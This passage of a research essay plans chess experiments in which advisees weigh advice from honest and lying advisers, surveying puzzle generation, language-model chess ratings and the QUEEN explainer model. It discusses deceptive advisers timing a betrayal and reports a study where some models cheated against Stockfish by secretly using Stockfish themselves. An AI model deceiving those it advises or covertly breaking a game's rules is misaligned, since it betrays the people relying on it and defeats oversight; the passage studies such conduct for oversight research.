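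The mixed condition alone would take 1,700 person-hours if each of its 170 games were like Alex's, which took four people two and a half hours. One reader suggested games of 20 to 30 minutes, in which advisees would consult their advisers only at critical moments. Zane replied that giving and weighing advice takes too long for very fast play. The experiment could also vary the time limit, since Max's fear of running out of time contributed to his defeat.

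Single positions would be easier to add, and a method for generating them already exists. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses a program that has Stockfish play at a randomly chosen strength, then looks for positions where Stockfish missed the only best move. The program discards positions where the best move is an obvious capture. Each remaining position comes with the wrong move that Stockfish chose at a known strength, which a lying adviser could recommend.

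Five people rated from 1700 to 2400 solved between 40% and 75% of their puzzles, so good advice could have helped all of them. Players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%, while one rated 2265 solved half. Each had only about 20 puzzles, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

### Language models as players

Using language models with chess engines for every role, as Zane suggested, would make a large study affordable. Le Mercier and colleagues spent about $1,100 on a language model to generate 37,352 labeled examples for training and testing their detectors. The experimenter could give the advisers strong engines, the opponent a weaker one, and the advisee none, so it matters how well the models play unaided.

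The best general-purpose models now play like strong club players. These are estimates from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, as of November 2026:

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
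| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |

The leaderboard estimates that its top model's rating equals about 2130 on the FIDE scale. All five models chose a legal move on the first attempt at least 98% of the time. In 2025, Kolasani and colleagues rated several models against an engine, and the strongest of them, OpenAI's o3 on its low setting, reached only 758 on a scale based on Chess.com ratings.

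These ratings depend heavily on the test. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, also had models play engines, and estimated the models' ratings on a Lichess scale from 32 games each. Their rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2201, is close to the leaderboard's, but their rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2071, is 484 points above the leaderboard's. An experimenter would therefore have to measure the advisee's unaided strength under the exact conditions of the study rather than rely on a published rating.

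Models can fill the advisee's role at many levels of skill. On the leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol's rating rises from 1225 to 1507 and then 1587 as its reasoning setting goes from low to high. An experimenter could therefore vary the advisee's chess strength without switching models. But less reasoning probably also makes a model worse at judging advice, so this wouldn't isolate the effect of chess skill.

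A weak advisee may also lose by making illegal moves, even if it hasn't followed bad advice. *Game Arena* (2026), which compared ten models available in February 2026, found that the weaker ones made more illegal moves as games went on.

Bhaskar and colleagues have built a strong chess program that explains its moves in words, which the 2020 proposal lacked for its advisers. Their model, QUEEN, connects part of the Leela engine to a small language model. In each round of training, it explains a position and then the positions that follow its three most promising moves. Another language model combines those explanations into a better one for the original position, and QUEEN trains on the result. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the Lichess rating of a typical grandmaster.

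QUEEN chooses moves better than it explains them. In positions from human games, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97% of the time, but a third of the lines it gave to support its choice contained a serious mistake. An AI judge rated its use of chess ideas 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An advisee who checked QUEEN's lines carefully could therefore mistake an honest adviser for a liar. A study would also need a hostile version of QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues did not train.

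The experimenters would have to control everybody's access to engines. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) describes a study in which some models playing against Stockfish cheated by using Stockfish themselves. An advisee that did this would no longer need advice. One LessWrong reader suggested limiting advisers to about three engine consultations per game. A dishonest adviser could save them for its betrayal, and the honest adviser wouldn't know when to use one in defense. Given Keren's results on well-timed engine moves, even this small allowance could decide many games.

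Results from model advisees might not hold for people, who get tired, know less chess than the best models and respond differently to persuasion. Models could still play the thousands of games needed to find out which rules and skill gaps matter most, so that only a few conditions would need to be tested with human advisees.
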